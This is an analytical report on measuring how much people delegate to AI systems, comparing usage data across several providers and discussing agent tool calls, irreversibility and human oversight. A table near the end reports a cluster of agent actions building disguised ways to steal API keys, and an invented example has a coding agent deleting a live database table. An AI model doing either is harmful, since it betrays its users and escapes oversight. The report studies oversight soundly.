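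On 1,000 test queries, Yang and colleagues' classifier matched the reference labels 89% of the time for broad topics, 81% for specific tasks and 83% for whether the use was personal, professional or educational. Another classifier decides whether a query should start the browser agent. About 10% of the queries it selects do not need an agent, and it misses about 10% of those that do. These errors roughly cancel out in the total number of agentic queries, though not necessarily within each type of task.

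OpenAI's researchers checked their classification prompts against human labels on messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Google tested its occupation and activity labels on synthetic data and with human raters, but Iscenko and colleagues describe the intent labels as a preliminary attempt. Google's automation figures come from the intent labels, so the low percentages deserve less confidence than the sample of almost 15 million interactions might suggest.

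### Is work use more delegated than personal use?

On ChatGPT, people ask for tasks to be done more often at work. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of the 2025 study, puts doing at 56% of work messages. Work made up about 30% of all messages and the overall doing share was 40%, so the share outside work must have been about

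(40 − 0.30 × 56) / 0.70 ≈ 33%

The gap may have widened since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, compared with about 1.7 times in these older figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that used OpenAI's labels, also found that work conversations leaned towards doing.

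But more doing does not necessarily mean less supervision. Writing is the most common work task on ChatGPT, and a request to tidy up a paragraph counts as doing even if the user wrote the original and checks every change.

Perplexity's figures don't show whether people at work are more likely than average to use its agent. Personal use accounted for 55% of agentic queries, professional use for 30% and educational use for 16%, but the comparison also requires the same breakdown for all Comet queries. People at work would be more likely than average to use the agent if professional use made up 20% of all queries, but less likely if it made up 40%.

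Google's intent labels cover only work, so they can't be used to compare work with personal use. In Google's data, automation was more than twice as common in routine mental tasks as in non-routine ones, which suggests that the type of work matters. The claim that people delegate more at work than in personal use therefore has good support for ChatGPT, if "doing" counts as delegation, but it hasn't been tested on these other products.

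### Have other providers' figures moved in the same direction?

The clearest trend in another company's chat data went the opposite way from Anthropic's. In mid-2024, asking and doing were about equally common on ChatGPT. By July 2025, asking had grown to 52% of messages and doing had declined. On Claude.ai, the directive share rose from 27% in December 2024 to 39% in August 2025. The two periods overlap only partly, but the data don't show a general move towards delegation.

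Some of the decline in ChatGPT's share of "doing" messages probably came from a growing proportion of personal use. According to UNU, non-work messages rose from 53% to over 70% of the total in a year. If "doing" had stayed at 56% of work messages and 33% of non-work messages, that change alone would have lowered its overall share from about 44% to 40%.

OpenAI's more recent publications describe a shift towards action. Its August 2026 post begins by claiming that AI "is moving from something people ask to something they put to work". But the post's evidence is a difference between work and personal use, not a change over time. Outside work, asking was still the largest category.

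The evidence of change is better among business customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex produced 64% of the combined output tokens of Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026. Since February, weekly Codex users in these companies had grown 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. Legal and sales presumably started with few users, but their growth suggests that agents are spreading beyond programmers.

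The 64% is not a share of tasks, though. If an average Codex task used 20 times as many output tokens as an average ChatGPT task, Codex would account for only about 8% of tasks:

(64 / 20) / (64 / 20 + 36) ≈ 0.08

*State of AI* (2026) has a similar limitation as a guide to delegation. It analyses 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies.

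Microsoft's data cover nine months of 2024 and end before Anthropic's series begins. Tomlinson and colleagues found that people used Copilot for increasingly varied work over that period. The number of user goals needed to cover 75% of activity rose from 20 to 28, but this doesn't measure how much work people delegated.

*AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a newer study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, found a 5% drop in the share of requests for information. Many occupations used the chatbot more for refining content than for looking things up, and the study describes use as generally assistive. A move from questions to editing would raise the "doing" share as OpenAI measures it, but wouldn't necessarily mean that people were handing over whole tasks.

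Half of all agentic queries in a 15-week Perplexity study came in the last three weeks. The surge came after Perplexity opened Comet to everyone on 2 October 2025, so it reflects wider access more than a change in habits. Google has published only one snapshot, from 6 to 19 April 2026. No second provider's data therefore confirm the rise in delegation in Anthropic's data up to August 2025 or the fall after it.

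### Do users, labels or products explain the differences?

Differences in how Google and Anthropic label conversations best explain the gap between their automation shares. Non-routine mental tasks made up 65% of Google's work interactions, routine mental tasks about 21%, and manual and interpersonal tasks the other 14%. Google reports only that automation accounted for "less than 10%" of the first group and "more than a quarter" of the second. If those shares were 9% and 27%, and the third group's share were 5%, which is a guess, the overall share would be about 12%. That is far below Anthropic's 44% for February 2026, but Google defines automation more narrowly, and its cluster labels can hide automated conversations.

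Axios' *Google* (2026) called Google's results "directionally similar" to those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but noted that Anthropic reported more automation. The similarity is weak evidence of a common pattern, because a narrow definition of automation is likely to produce a low share however people use AI. Product differences may also contribute to the gap, since Google's sample includes AI Mode, a search product that people presumably use mostly to find information. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* says the data leave out agentic coding and the company's enterprise platforms.

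ChatGPT's figure is also lower than Anthropic's, and a difference in users and their tasks is a more plausible explanation than the wording of the labels. OpenAI describes coding as a niche activity on ChatGPT, whereas it is one of the main uses of Claude, and *How People Use ChatGPT* found that programming leans strongly towards "doing". The labels can't explain the gap because "doing" is broader than automation and includes most requests to revise a draft, which should make ChatGPT's figure higher.

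Counting messages instead of conversations may also lower OpenAI's figure, because a string of questions counts several times while a task delegated in one message counts once.

The product probably has the most influence on how people use agents. In OpenAI's business data, writing is the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and operating computer systems or agents make up nearly 75% of agentic messages. OpenAI says both products run on the same models, so the models alone can't explain the difference. But users may choose the agent because they already have a different kind of task in mind.

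Studies within one company avoid some of the problems of comparing labels. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compare Perplexity's search product with Computer, its agent for longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines Codex use among individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. The staff have no usage limits, so they are a useful guide to heavy use but not to typical use.

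Even an agent's log does not show how much of a job someone delegated. Yang, Yonack and colleagues warn against using their results to infer a balance between automation and augmentation, because a user may give the agent only some parts of a task. Of the ten most common tasks in their data, only editing documents and managing account settings clearly change something. Most of the others involved finding, summarising or navigating information.

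### What can outsiders check?

OpenAI offers the most useful published series for following a trend. OpenAI (2026) launched Signals in February as a regularly updated public dataset, and anyone can download and reuse *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The individual data now run from July 2024 to September 2026. In the first release, each month's figures came from 100,000 messages, with a little random noise added to protect privacy. One file gives asking, doing and expressing separately for work and personal messages, and another gives the share of messages that are for work. With both, an analyst can separate a change in how people use ChatGPT at work from a change in how much of its use is for work.

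Tomlinson and colleagues have published their measures for each occupation and work activity, but not the conversations behind them. Perplexity reports only aggregated results, and Google restricts access to its final dataset to a small team. Outsiders therefore cannot relabel any of these companies' conversations using another company's classification scheme.

Researchers can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's classification schemes using WildChat, which contains the text of real conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied OpenAI's prompts to WildChat's Australian conversations. Running Anthropic's five-mode prompt on the same text would show how many "doing" messages come from directive conversations and how many from task iteration. It would also show how far the two schemes diverge on the same conversations. The result would not provide a reliable conversion between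 ChatGPT's and Claude's figures, because WildChat's users agreed to share their chats and may not be typical.

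## Do changes in users and tasks explain the trend?

Changes in the mix of tasks probably explain no more than a quarter of the 8-point rise in Claude.ai's automation share up to August 2025. They could explain more of the 4-point fall by November, and perhaps all of the 1-point fall by February 2026. Changes in who uses Claude are harder to rule out, because Anthropic has published little about them.

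A change in the mix of users or tasks can shift an average even if behaviour within each group stays the same, which is called a composition effect.

### Splitting a change into mix and behaviour

Suppose an analyst sorts all conversations into groups, such as occupations or countries. If w is a group's fraction of the conversations and a is its automation share, the overall share is

S = Σ w·a

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. Between two samples, the overall share changes by

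change in S = Σ ā·Δw + Σ w̄·Δa

Δ is the change between the samples, and a bar marks the average of the two samples' values. The first sum is the mix part, and the second is the behaviour part. Using averages makes the two parts add up exactly to the total change. Using the first sample's values instead would leave a remainder that belongs to neither part.

In this invented example, people delegate less in both groups, but the total goes up:

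| Group | Fraction of conversations, before | Fraction of conversations, after | Automation share, before | Automation share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 50% | 70% | 66% |
| Everything else | 70% | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| All conversations | 100% | 100% | 42% | 46% |

The mix part is 68 × 0.2 − 28 × 0.2 = 8 points, and the behaviour part is −4 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = −4 points. Together they give the 4-point rise.

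With two groups, the mix part is the shift in weight multiplied by the gap between the groups. Here, 20% of conversations moved across a gap of 40 points, which gives 8 points. This formula is a useful check on claims about composition, because a small shift between similar groups can't change the total much. A 4-point change requires a tenth of all conversations to move across a 40-point gap, or a fifth to move across a 20-point gap.

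The split depends on the choice of groups. If programmers stop debugging and start writing new programs, a split by occupation counts any resulting change as behaviour, because both tasks belong to the same occupation. Any change caused by a new classifier is also counted as behaviour.

If a million new users join and hand over most of their tasks to Claude, the resulting composition effect is a real increase in delegation, not a measurement error. But it is not evidence that existing users have come to trust Claude more, and that growth in trust is the first step in the argument linking delegation to agentic risk.

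### Tasks and occupations

People automate some tasks more than others. *Economic primitives* lists the words most typical of the tasks in each mode. Directive tasks tend to involve creating, developing and drafting, while task iteration tends to involve editing, rewriting and revising. A shift from editing to drafting would therefore raise the automation share. A shift towards more educated users might not, because Anthropic found almost no relationship between a task's automation share and the years of schooling needed to understand the prompts.

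Appel and colleagues wrote that the growth in directive conversations up to August 2025 was "not driven by changes in task mix", since it appeared across a wide range of occupational categories. They didn't estimate the effect of task mix, but the occupational shares they published allow a rough estimate. Between the first sample and August, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by about 1 percentage point, business and financial tasks by 3 and management tasks by 2. Education grew by 3 points and science by 1. If 6% of conversations moved to groups with automation shares 30 points higher, which is a generous assumption, the overall automation share would have risen by 1.8 points. The growth in education may have lowered it, because many students want explanations.

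A split by occupation would miss the shift from debugging to writing new code. Conversations about writing new code grew by 4.5 points as a share of all conversations. If they were 50 points more likely to be directive than the conversations they replaced, the shift would explain about 2 points of the 12-point rise in the directive share. It would add less to the automation share, because debugging conversations are often feedback loops, which already count as automation.

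Anthropic called the November reversal "broad-based" after comparing directive, task iteration and learning shares within each major occupational group. The comparison left out tasks with fewer than 100 conversations. Usage did shift toward occupations with more augmentation. Education grew from 12% to 15% of conversations, writing and design also grew, and computer and mathematical tasks fell from 36% to 34%. If 5% of conversations moved to groups that were 30 points less automated, this would explain 1.5 points of the 4-point fall in automation.

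Comparing occupations cannot rule out a change in users. Suppose that, in every occupation, existing users automate 40% of their conversations and newcomers automate 55%. If newcomers grow from a tenth of conversations to half, every occupation's automation share rises from 41.5% to 47.5%, even though no individual has changed how they use AI. Appel and colleagues said their new country data would help to separate changes in users from trends over time. But August was the first sample with a country breakdown, so researchers can't use those data to explain the earlier rise.

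The gap between accounts less than six months old and older ones was 8.3 points in February 2026, which seems too small to explain that rise by itself. Newer users' weight would have to grow by 96 percentage points to raise the share by 8 points. A more realistic increase of 20 points in their weight would raise the share by 1.7 points. However, the gap may have been wider in 2025, and splitting accounts at six months hides differences within each group.

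### Work, coursework and personal use

In *Learning curves*, Anthropic reported that personal use grew from 35% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. That leaves work at 46% in both months. Anthropic attributed part of the drop in coursework to winter holidays in some countries, and linked the growth in personal use to an increase in sign-ups that brought in more casual users. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the API.

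How the shift from coursework to personal use affects the automation share depends on how automated each category is, and Anthropic has not published either figure. If personal conversations were 14 percentage points less automated than coursework, the shift would lower the overall share by 1 point, which is as much as it fell in February.

That gap is plausible but uncertain. Anthropic found more simple factual questions, about topics such as sports results and the weather, and a classifier would probably label many of these as learning. This fits the small increase in learning conversations that Anthropic reported. But requests typical of the newest users also included writing haikus, and someone who asks for a haiku and then leaves has made a directive request. If casual users mostly make requests like that, the shift toward them would have raised the automation share, so the share could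 have fallen only if other users delegated less.

School holidays may also have contributed to the August peak. Most schools and universities in the northern hemisphere were on holiday during the August sample, but the November sample falls in term time. If coursework's share of conversations had been 7 points lower in August, and the conversations that replaced it were 20 points more automated, the holidays would have added 1.4 points to the peak. Educational tasks did become more common between August and November, which fits this explanation. However, they were already more common in August than in the first sample, so any holiday effect was too weak to reverse their growth.

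### Why do countries with less use delegate more?

Appel and colleagues compared delegation in countries with more and less use per person, as measured by the Anthropic AI Usage Index. The index divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population (ages 15 to 64), so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. In August 2025, Israel had the highest value, 7, while the United States had 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The top quarter of countries had values of 1.84 or higher, and the bottom quarter had values of 0.36 or lower.

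The adjustment for tasks had three steps:

1. For each country, they multiplied every task's share of the country's conversations by that task's automation rate worldwide, then added up the results. This gives the automation share one would expect from the country's tasks alone.
2. They used regression to remove whatever this expected share could predict from the country's actual automation share. They did the same for the usage index.
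3. They compared what was left of the two measures, using only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample.

The regression coefficient was −3.112 (p < 0.001). If the regression used the usage index itself, as its description suggests, each extra point on the index is associated with an automation share about 3 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the country's mix of tasks. Two countries with the same mix of tasks but the usage levels of India and the United States would then differ by about 10 percentage points. If the regression used the logarithm of the index, as Anthropic does in some other charts, the difference would be about 8 points. The R² was 0.394, so usage accounts for 39% of the variation between countries that remains after the adjustment for tasks.

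Small countries make this result less precise. With 200 conversations, the margin of error on an automation share near 50% is about 7 points. Anthropic's privacy cut-off of 15 conversations also applies to each task within a country, so a country with 200 conversations can have at most 13 visible tasks. Its expected share is therefore based on very incomplete data about what people there do.

The pattern appeared again in November 2025. Countries with more use per head had lower automation shares, and their users also left fewer decisions to Claude. Across US states, the relationship was not statistically significant. Anthropic suggested that incomes and uses may vary too little within the United States to reveal it. With only about 50 states, this is weak evidence against the pattern, but nobody has shown the pattern among places that share a language and a national economy. Abusive traffic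 can also distort the figures for small places. Anthropic left the Seychelles and Wyoming out of the November comparisons because such traffic made up a large part of their usage.

Appel and colleagues speculated that cultural or economic differences might explain the result, or that the first people to adopt AI in any country use it in a more automated way. The early-adopter explanation fits poorly with the finding that users who joined earlier delegate less, although many early adopters in a low-use country may have joined recently.

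The survey in Anthropic's June 2026 report provides some support for an economic explanation. Respondents in high-income countries estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their own work tasks than other respondents did, by about 10 percentage points. If AI really can do more of the work that people in poorer countries bring to it, they have more reason to hand tasks over.

Coursework could also explain why some countries have higher automation shares than their tasks predict. It is most common in the countries with the lowest incomes, and matching conversations to occupational tasks doesn't separate a student's essay from a professional's report. If students delegate more of their writing than professionals do, countries with many students will have higher automation shares than other countries with the same measured tasks. Classifier errors that differ between languages could produce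 a similar pattern.

### What would faster growth in low-use countries do?

If low-use countries made up a larger part of Claude's traffic, the global automation share would probably rise, but not by much. India accounted for 7.2% of conversations in August 2025. If India's share doubled, and Indian conversations were 10 percentage points more automated than the ones they displaced, the global automation share would rise by 0.7 percentage points.

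A forecast should use the full gap between countries, not the gap that remains after adjusting for tasks. More than half of India's usage was coding, compared with about a third worldwide. The adjustment removes any difference in automation that comes from this extra coding, but that difference would still affect the global automation share.

Growth may also change how people in these countries use Claude. Suppose low-use countries supply 20% of conversations and automate 53% of them, while the rest of the world automates 43%. The global automation share is then 45%. If the low-use countries grow to 30% of conversations, but their automation share falls to 50% as more people there take up Claude, the global share becomes 45.1%. The change in mix raises it by about 0.9 points, and the change in behaviour lowers it by almost as much. It is unknown whether countries follow this path, because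 comparing them at one point in time does not show how any of them will change.

There is little sign that growth in low-use countries has driven the trend so far. Anthropic found that gaps in usage between countries were stable from August to November 2025. By February 2026, the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted usage had risen from 45% to 48%. These figures can't serve as weights in the formula because they are adjusted for population, but they suggest that low-use countries were not catching up.

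### Differences between women and men

In Anthropic's June 2026 survey, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after adjusting for occupation. Only 12% of the sample, about 1,200 people, were women. That is enough to detect a difference of this size, but they may not be typical of women who use Claude. The sample also leaves out people with few sessions, so the result describes fairly regular users.

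The difference equals 0.33 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 22 points. People of the same gender therefore differ far more than the average woman differs from the average man. Given the makeup of the sample, gender accounts for only about 1% of the variation in individual automation shares.

Some of the difference may come from the products people use. Claude Code's share of sessions was 6.3 points lower for women than for men, again after adjusting for occupation. The study includes these sessions in its automation shares. If the automation share were 40 points higher in Claude Code than elsewhere, the gap in Claude Code use would account for about 2.5 of the 7.3 points. Women also spent more active time in chat, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of more collaborative use.

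If the 7.3-point difference held for all of Claude's traffic, and women's share of conversations rose from 12% to 30%, the overall automation share would drop by about 1.3 points, a noticeable part of the November fall. But Anthropic has not published women's share of conversations at any date, so we cannot tell whether such a shift took place.

### How much is left for behaviour?

The effects of occupation, country, use type and time since joining overlap, so adding them would count some changes twice. For example, personal use made up 44% of the newest users' conversations in February 2026, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. An influx of new users would therefore appear as a change in both time since joining and use type.

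The choice of classifier affects the measured rise up to August 2025 more than the mix of occupations does, since using Sonnet 3.7's labels halves the rise to 4 points. If changes in occupational mix accounted for up to 2 of those points, at least 2 would still need another explanation. It would be reasonable to explain them by existing users delegating more, or by an influx of people who delegate more in every occupation.

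The November fall is weaker evidence of a change in habits. Changes in occupational mix could explain more than a third of it, and the switch to Sonnet 4.5 could explain the rest. The February fall is so small that any of several shifts in composition could have caused it.

A steady total can also hide a real change. If newcomers had raised the automation share by 2 points in February while existing users lowered it by 3 by delegating less, the total would still have fallen by 1 point. An analyst who looked only at the total would miss both changes, even if one of them mattered for how people supervise agents.

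### Can outsiders calculate the split?

An analyst could use public data to split the change from August to November 2025 by task. Anthropic's documentation for each of the two releases lists a table that breaks down each task's conversations by collaboration mode. The analyst could take each task's share of conversations as *w* and the sum of its directive and feedback-loop shares as *a*, then apply the formula. Both releases also give each country's share of usage and its mix of modes, so the analyst could split the change by country separately. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), the public repository for the index, also includes a file of automation and augmentation by task for the March 2025 release.

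The analyst would have to treat missing labels consistently. In both releases, the percentages within each task add up to 100% only if they include conversations that Anthropic hid for privacy or could not classify. The ready-made automation share in the August data leaves those conversations out. Mixing the two methods would make behaviour appear to change even if it had not. For rare tasks, a whole mode may be hidden, so it would be sensible to check whether the result holds for common tasks alone.

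The same data do not support a split by use type, gender or time since joining. The August data have no labels for work, coursework and personal use. The November data show how each task divides among these three use types, but not how often people automate within each. An analyst could fill this gap by assuming that personal and coursework conversations about the same task are equally automated, but that would ignore part of the difference the split is meant to measure.

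Anthropic could fill this gap. In a June 2026 report, it separated the effects of mix and behaviour when comparing AI autonomy in Claude Code and its other products. It also found that the mix of outputs explained about 44% of the tendency for conversations about higher-paid work to use more tokens. The same method would work for the automation share if Anthropic applied one classifier to both periods. With different classifiers, the change attributed to behaviour would include the effect of switching classifiers, so a split by task and country could not show how much people's behaviour had changed.

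## Does a directive conversation mean an AI acted unattended?

Even proof that people delegate more would not show that AI systems take more actions without supervision. Anthropic gives translating a paragraph into French as an example of a task that is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. In a chat window, the translation also changes nothing until the user does something with it.

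An AI takes a consequential action unattended only if it has a tool that can change something, uses it in a way that matters, and does so without human review beforehand. A conversation can be labeled directive whether all of these conditions are met or none are.

### What the AI autonomy score adds

A platform with a larger directive share can have a lower average AI autonomy score, Anthropic's rating from 1 to 5 of how much decision-making the user left to Claude. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, compared with 32% of Claude.ai conversations, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average.

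One likely reason is that software tends to send narrow, fully specified requests, while people bring larger tasks to chat. Anthropic estimated that a person without AI would need 3.1 hours for the average chat task and 1.7 hours for the average API task. Chat users also more often brought tasks they could not have completed alone.

An official would worry more about the API than chat if they ranked the two by directive share, but less if they used the autonomy score. Neither ranking accounts for what tools the AI had.

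However, countries with higher automation shares also tend to have higher autonomy scores, so the label carries some information about who makes the decisions.

In Anthropic's June 2026 report, calculations, translations and answers to questions had the lowest autonomy scores. Apps, websites, games and presentations had some of the highest, because they involve many choices that the user never specifies. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork for 26 of the 31 output types, with a gap of 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets. Most of the overall gap between the products came from people delegating more of the same tasks, not from a different mix of outputs.

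A high autonomy score is only weak evidence of danger. Someone who asks for a browser game and accepts whatever comes back gives Claude a lot of freedom, but the worst likely result is a bad game. Claude has hardly any freedom when it is told to delete every customer account inactive since 2023, yet deleting them could do lasting damage.

### Five questions behind one label

To tell whether an AI acted unattended, and whether it mattered, one has to answer five separate questions:

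- Who decides what to do and how to do it?
- Who carries it out?
- Can the AI's tools change anything?
- Would the change matter?
- Does anyone check the action before it takes effect?

The cases in this table are invented:

| Case | Likely label | Who decides | Who executes | Tools can change something | Change matters | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tourist has a chatbot translate a menu | Directive | Mostly the tourist | AI | No | No | Nothing to check |
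| An agent issues refunds overnight under a shop's written rules | Directive | Mostly the shop | AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same agent prepares refunds and a clerk approves each one | Directive | The shop and the clerk | AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer and a coding agent revise a database plan for two hours, and the agent deletes a live table along the way | Task iteration | Both | AI | Yes | Yes | No |

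Both refund agents get the same label, although only the overnight one acts unattended. The engineer's session counts towards augmentation, even though it contains the most damaging action in the table.

Researchers also use the word "autonomy" for different items on this list. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it as the extent to which an agent "is designed to act without user involvement", and sorts agents by the user's role. The overnight refund agent is highly autonomous by that definition but has little autonomy by Anthropic's, because the shop's rules settle most of its decisions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, avoids some of this confusion by scoring the code that runs an agent separately for impact and oversight.

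The best evidence about tools comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Stein used a Claude model to sort the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The share of use involving action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

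Over nearly the same period, the automation share on Claude.ai rose from 41% to 44%. Agents' access to action tools can therefore expand quickly while the automation share in chat hardly moves. The tool-access and automation figures cover different users, though, so they can't show what any one group did.

Stein's usage figures are rough because they come from download counts for 3,854 of the 19,388 software packages in the study, and downloads record installations rather than use by agents. Developers are probably overrepresented. The protocol was also new in November 2024, so the 27% describes a small group of early adopters.

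Stein also points out that an agent's tools determine what it can do, but not how much it does without asking, which depends on its configuration. A coding agent with permission to edit files might stop for approval before every edit or make fifty edits in a row. Counting action tools therefore can't replace evidence about supervision.

Stakes are harder to measure than tools. Stein estimated them from a US survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. On this measure, most action tools support medium-stakes work. But the rating applies to a whole occupation, so a tool for accountants gets the same rating whether it corrects a typing error or transfers a million dollars.

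### What agents did in a million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents examines their actions more directly. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, for example to read a file or send a message. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude assess each one in context, including the developer's instructions to the agent and the conversation so far.

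Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude also rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. These are some of the clusters it listed as examples of high risk or high autonomy:

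| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
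| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking whether a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real attacks. An agent that checks a server every few minutes works almost independently but can do little harm. An agent that fetches medical records follows explicit requests but could expose private data, so even a tool that only reads can be dangerous.

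A cluster's average risk score can hide dangerous calls. If a cluster contains 95 calls with a risk score of 1 and five with a score of 9, its average is 1.4, which looks harmless. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so an unusual practice at two or three companies would not appear.

The study is also limited to one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the cryptocurrency trades may never have taken place. The study sampled calls rather than agents, so agents that make many calls count for more.

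### How many irreversible calls had no human involved?

The published percentages don't show how many irreversible tool calls had no apparent human involvement. Out of a million tool calls, 8,000 (0.8%) would be irreversible and 270,000 (27%) would have no apparent human involvement. The overlap could be anywhere from 0, if a human appeared to be involved in every irreversible call, to 8,000, if a human appeared to be involved in none of them.

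If the two traits were independent, the figure would be

1,000,000 × 0.008 × 0.27 = 2,160

Independence is only a convenient assumption, however. Other rates of human involvement in irreversible calls give very different results:

| Irreversible calls with a human involved | Irreversible calls with no human, per million |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 800 |
| 73% (independence) | 2,160 |
| 50% | 4,000 |
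| 0% | 8,000 |

One reason to expect a figure lower than 2,160 is that a sensible developer will require approval for payments before requiring it for file searches. But companies also automate some irreversible actions to save staff time, such as replies to routine customer emails, and this could push the figure higher.

Task complexity gives another rough estimate. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. If irreversible calls had the same rates, between 1,040 and 2,640 of every million calls would be irreversible and have no human involved. This range is narrower only because it assumes that irreversible calls are supervised as often as other calls of the same complexity.

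The joint figure is necessary because the separate percentages can stay constant while the danger grows. Suppose that in January a person is involved in every irreversible call, and by June in none of them, but people are involved in 8,000 more harmless calls per million. The published figures would still show 73% of calls involving a person and 0.8% being irreversible, even though unattended irreversible calls had risen from 0 to 8,000 per million.

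Classification errors add to the uncertainty. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. If the true rate were 60% instead of 73%, and involvement were independent of irreversibility, 3,200 irreversible calls would have had no human involvement, rather than 2,160. The maximum would still be 8,000, the total number of irreversible calls.

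That number could be wrong too, because even a small error rate matters when a trait is rare. If Claude mislabelled just 0.5% of reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would be false alarms. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true count would be 16,000.

Anthropic could probably use its existing labels to calculate what proportion of apparently irreversible calls had no human involved. Its sample contained about 8,000 such calls, enough to estimate that proportion to within about 1 percentage point, ignoring labelling errors.

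Even then, the result would not count unattended consequential actions. A customer who chats with a support agent is involved "in some way" but may never see the action the agent takes on their account. Whether an action is reversible also doesn't determine how serious it is. Sending a meeting reminder is irreversible but trivial, while a faulty update to a hospital's booking system could cause patients to miss appointments even if an engineer can undo it within an hour.

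A rate of 0.8% per call can also make irreversible actions sound rarer than they are for someone who runs agents every day. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a run of 40 calls would have a 27% chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.992⁴⁰ ≈ 0.27

In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer runs would contain one and some would contain several.

### How long agents work between prompts

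In Claude Code, Anthropic can link calls into whole sessions. For the February study, it measured the length of each turn, which is how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

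The directive share can't show this change because it counts a 45-second task and a 45-minute task equally. The median turn length would not have shown it either, because the typical turn hardly changed while the longest turns grew longer.

But turn length is an imperfect measure of unsupervised work. The user may watch the screen throughout a 45-minute turn, or leave during a 45-second turn in which Claude deletes a folder. Turn length also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic released a mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If writing output took up all of the time, this mode could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes with the same actions in it.

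The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggested that newer users had changed the average, since the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February, and that people had moved from holiday projects to more limited work tasks. Both explanations are composition effects, so turn length has some of the same problems as the automation share.

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of Claude's stops offered the user a choice between approaches, while 11% asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Only the requests for approval clearly give a person the chance to prevent a particular action. But any question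 adds back-and-forth, so sessions with an agent that asks more questions may also look less directive.

### Who makes the decisions in Claude Code

Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

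On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A single autonomy score would hide this difference. In a session with 10 planning and 20 execution decisions, a user with the average shares would make 7 + 4 = 11 of the 30 decisions, or 37%. Whether that user seems to be in charge depends on how much weight one gives to planning.

A person's planning doesn't necessarily prevent harm when an AI carries out the plan. For example, an engineer might decide to move a company's customer records to a new database and let Claude choose the commands. One badly chosen command could erase the records even though the engineer made the main decision.

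In the same analysis, a typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around 10 actions per prompt on average, sometimes over 100. It took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. People who leave more decisions to Claude therefore tend to let it do more before they respond, which is some support for using delegation as a warning sign.

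A long chain of actions isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, however. Prompts from users whom Claude rated as experts in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Experts may give instructions that Claude can follow for longer without help.

Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from this analysis, and says such use is a substantial share of activity. The 70% and 20% figures therefore describe people who were present at least at the start and usually sent several messages.

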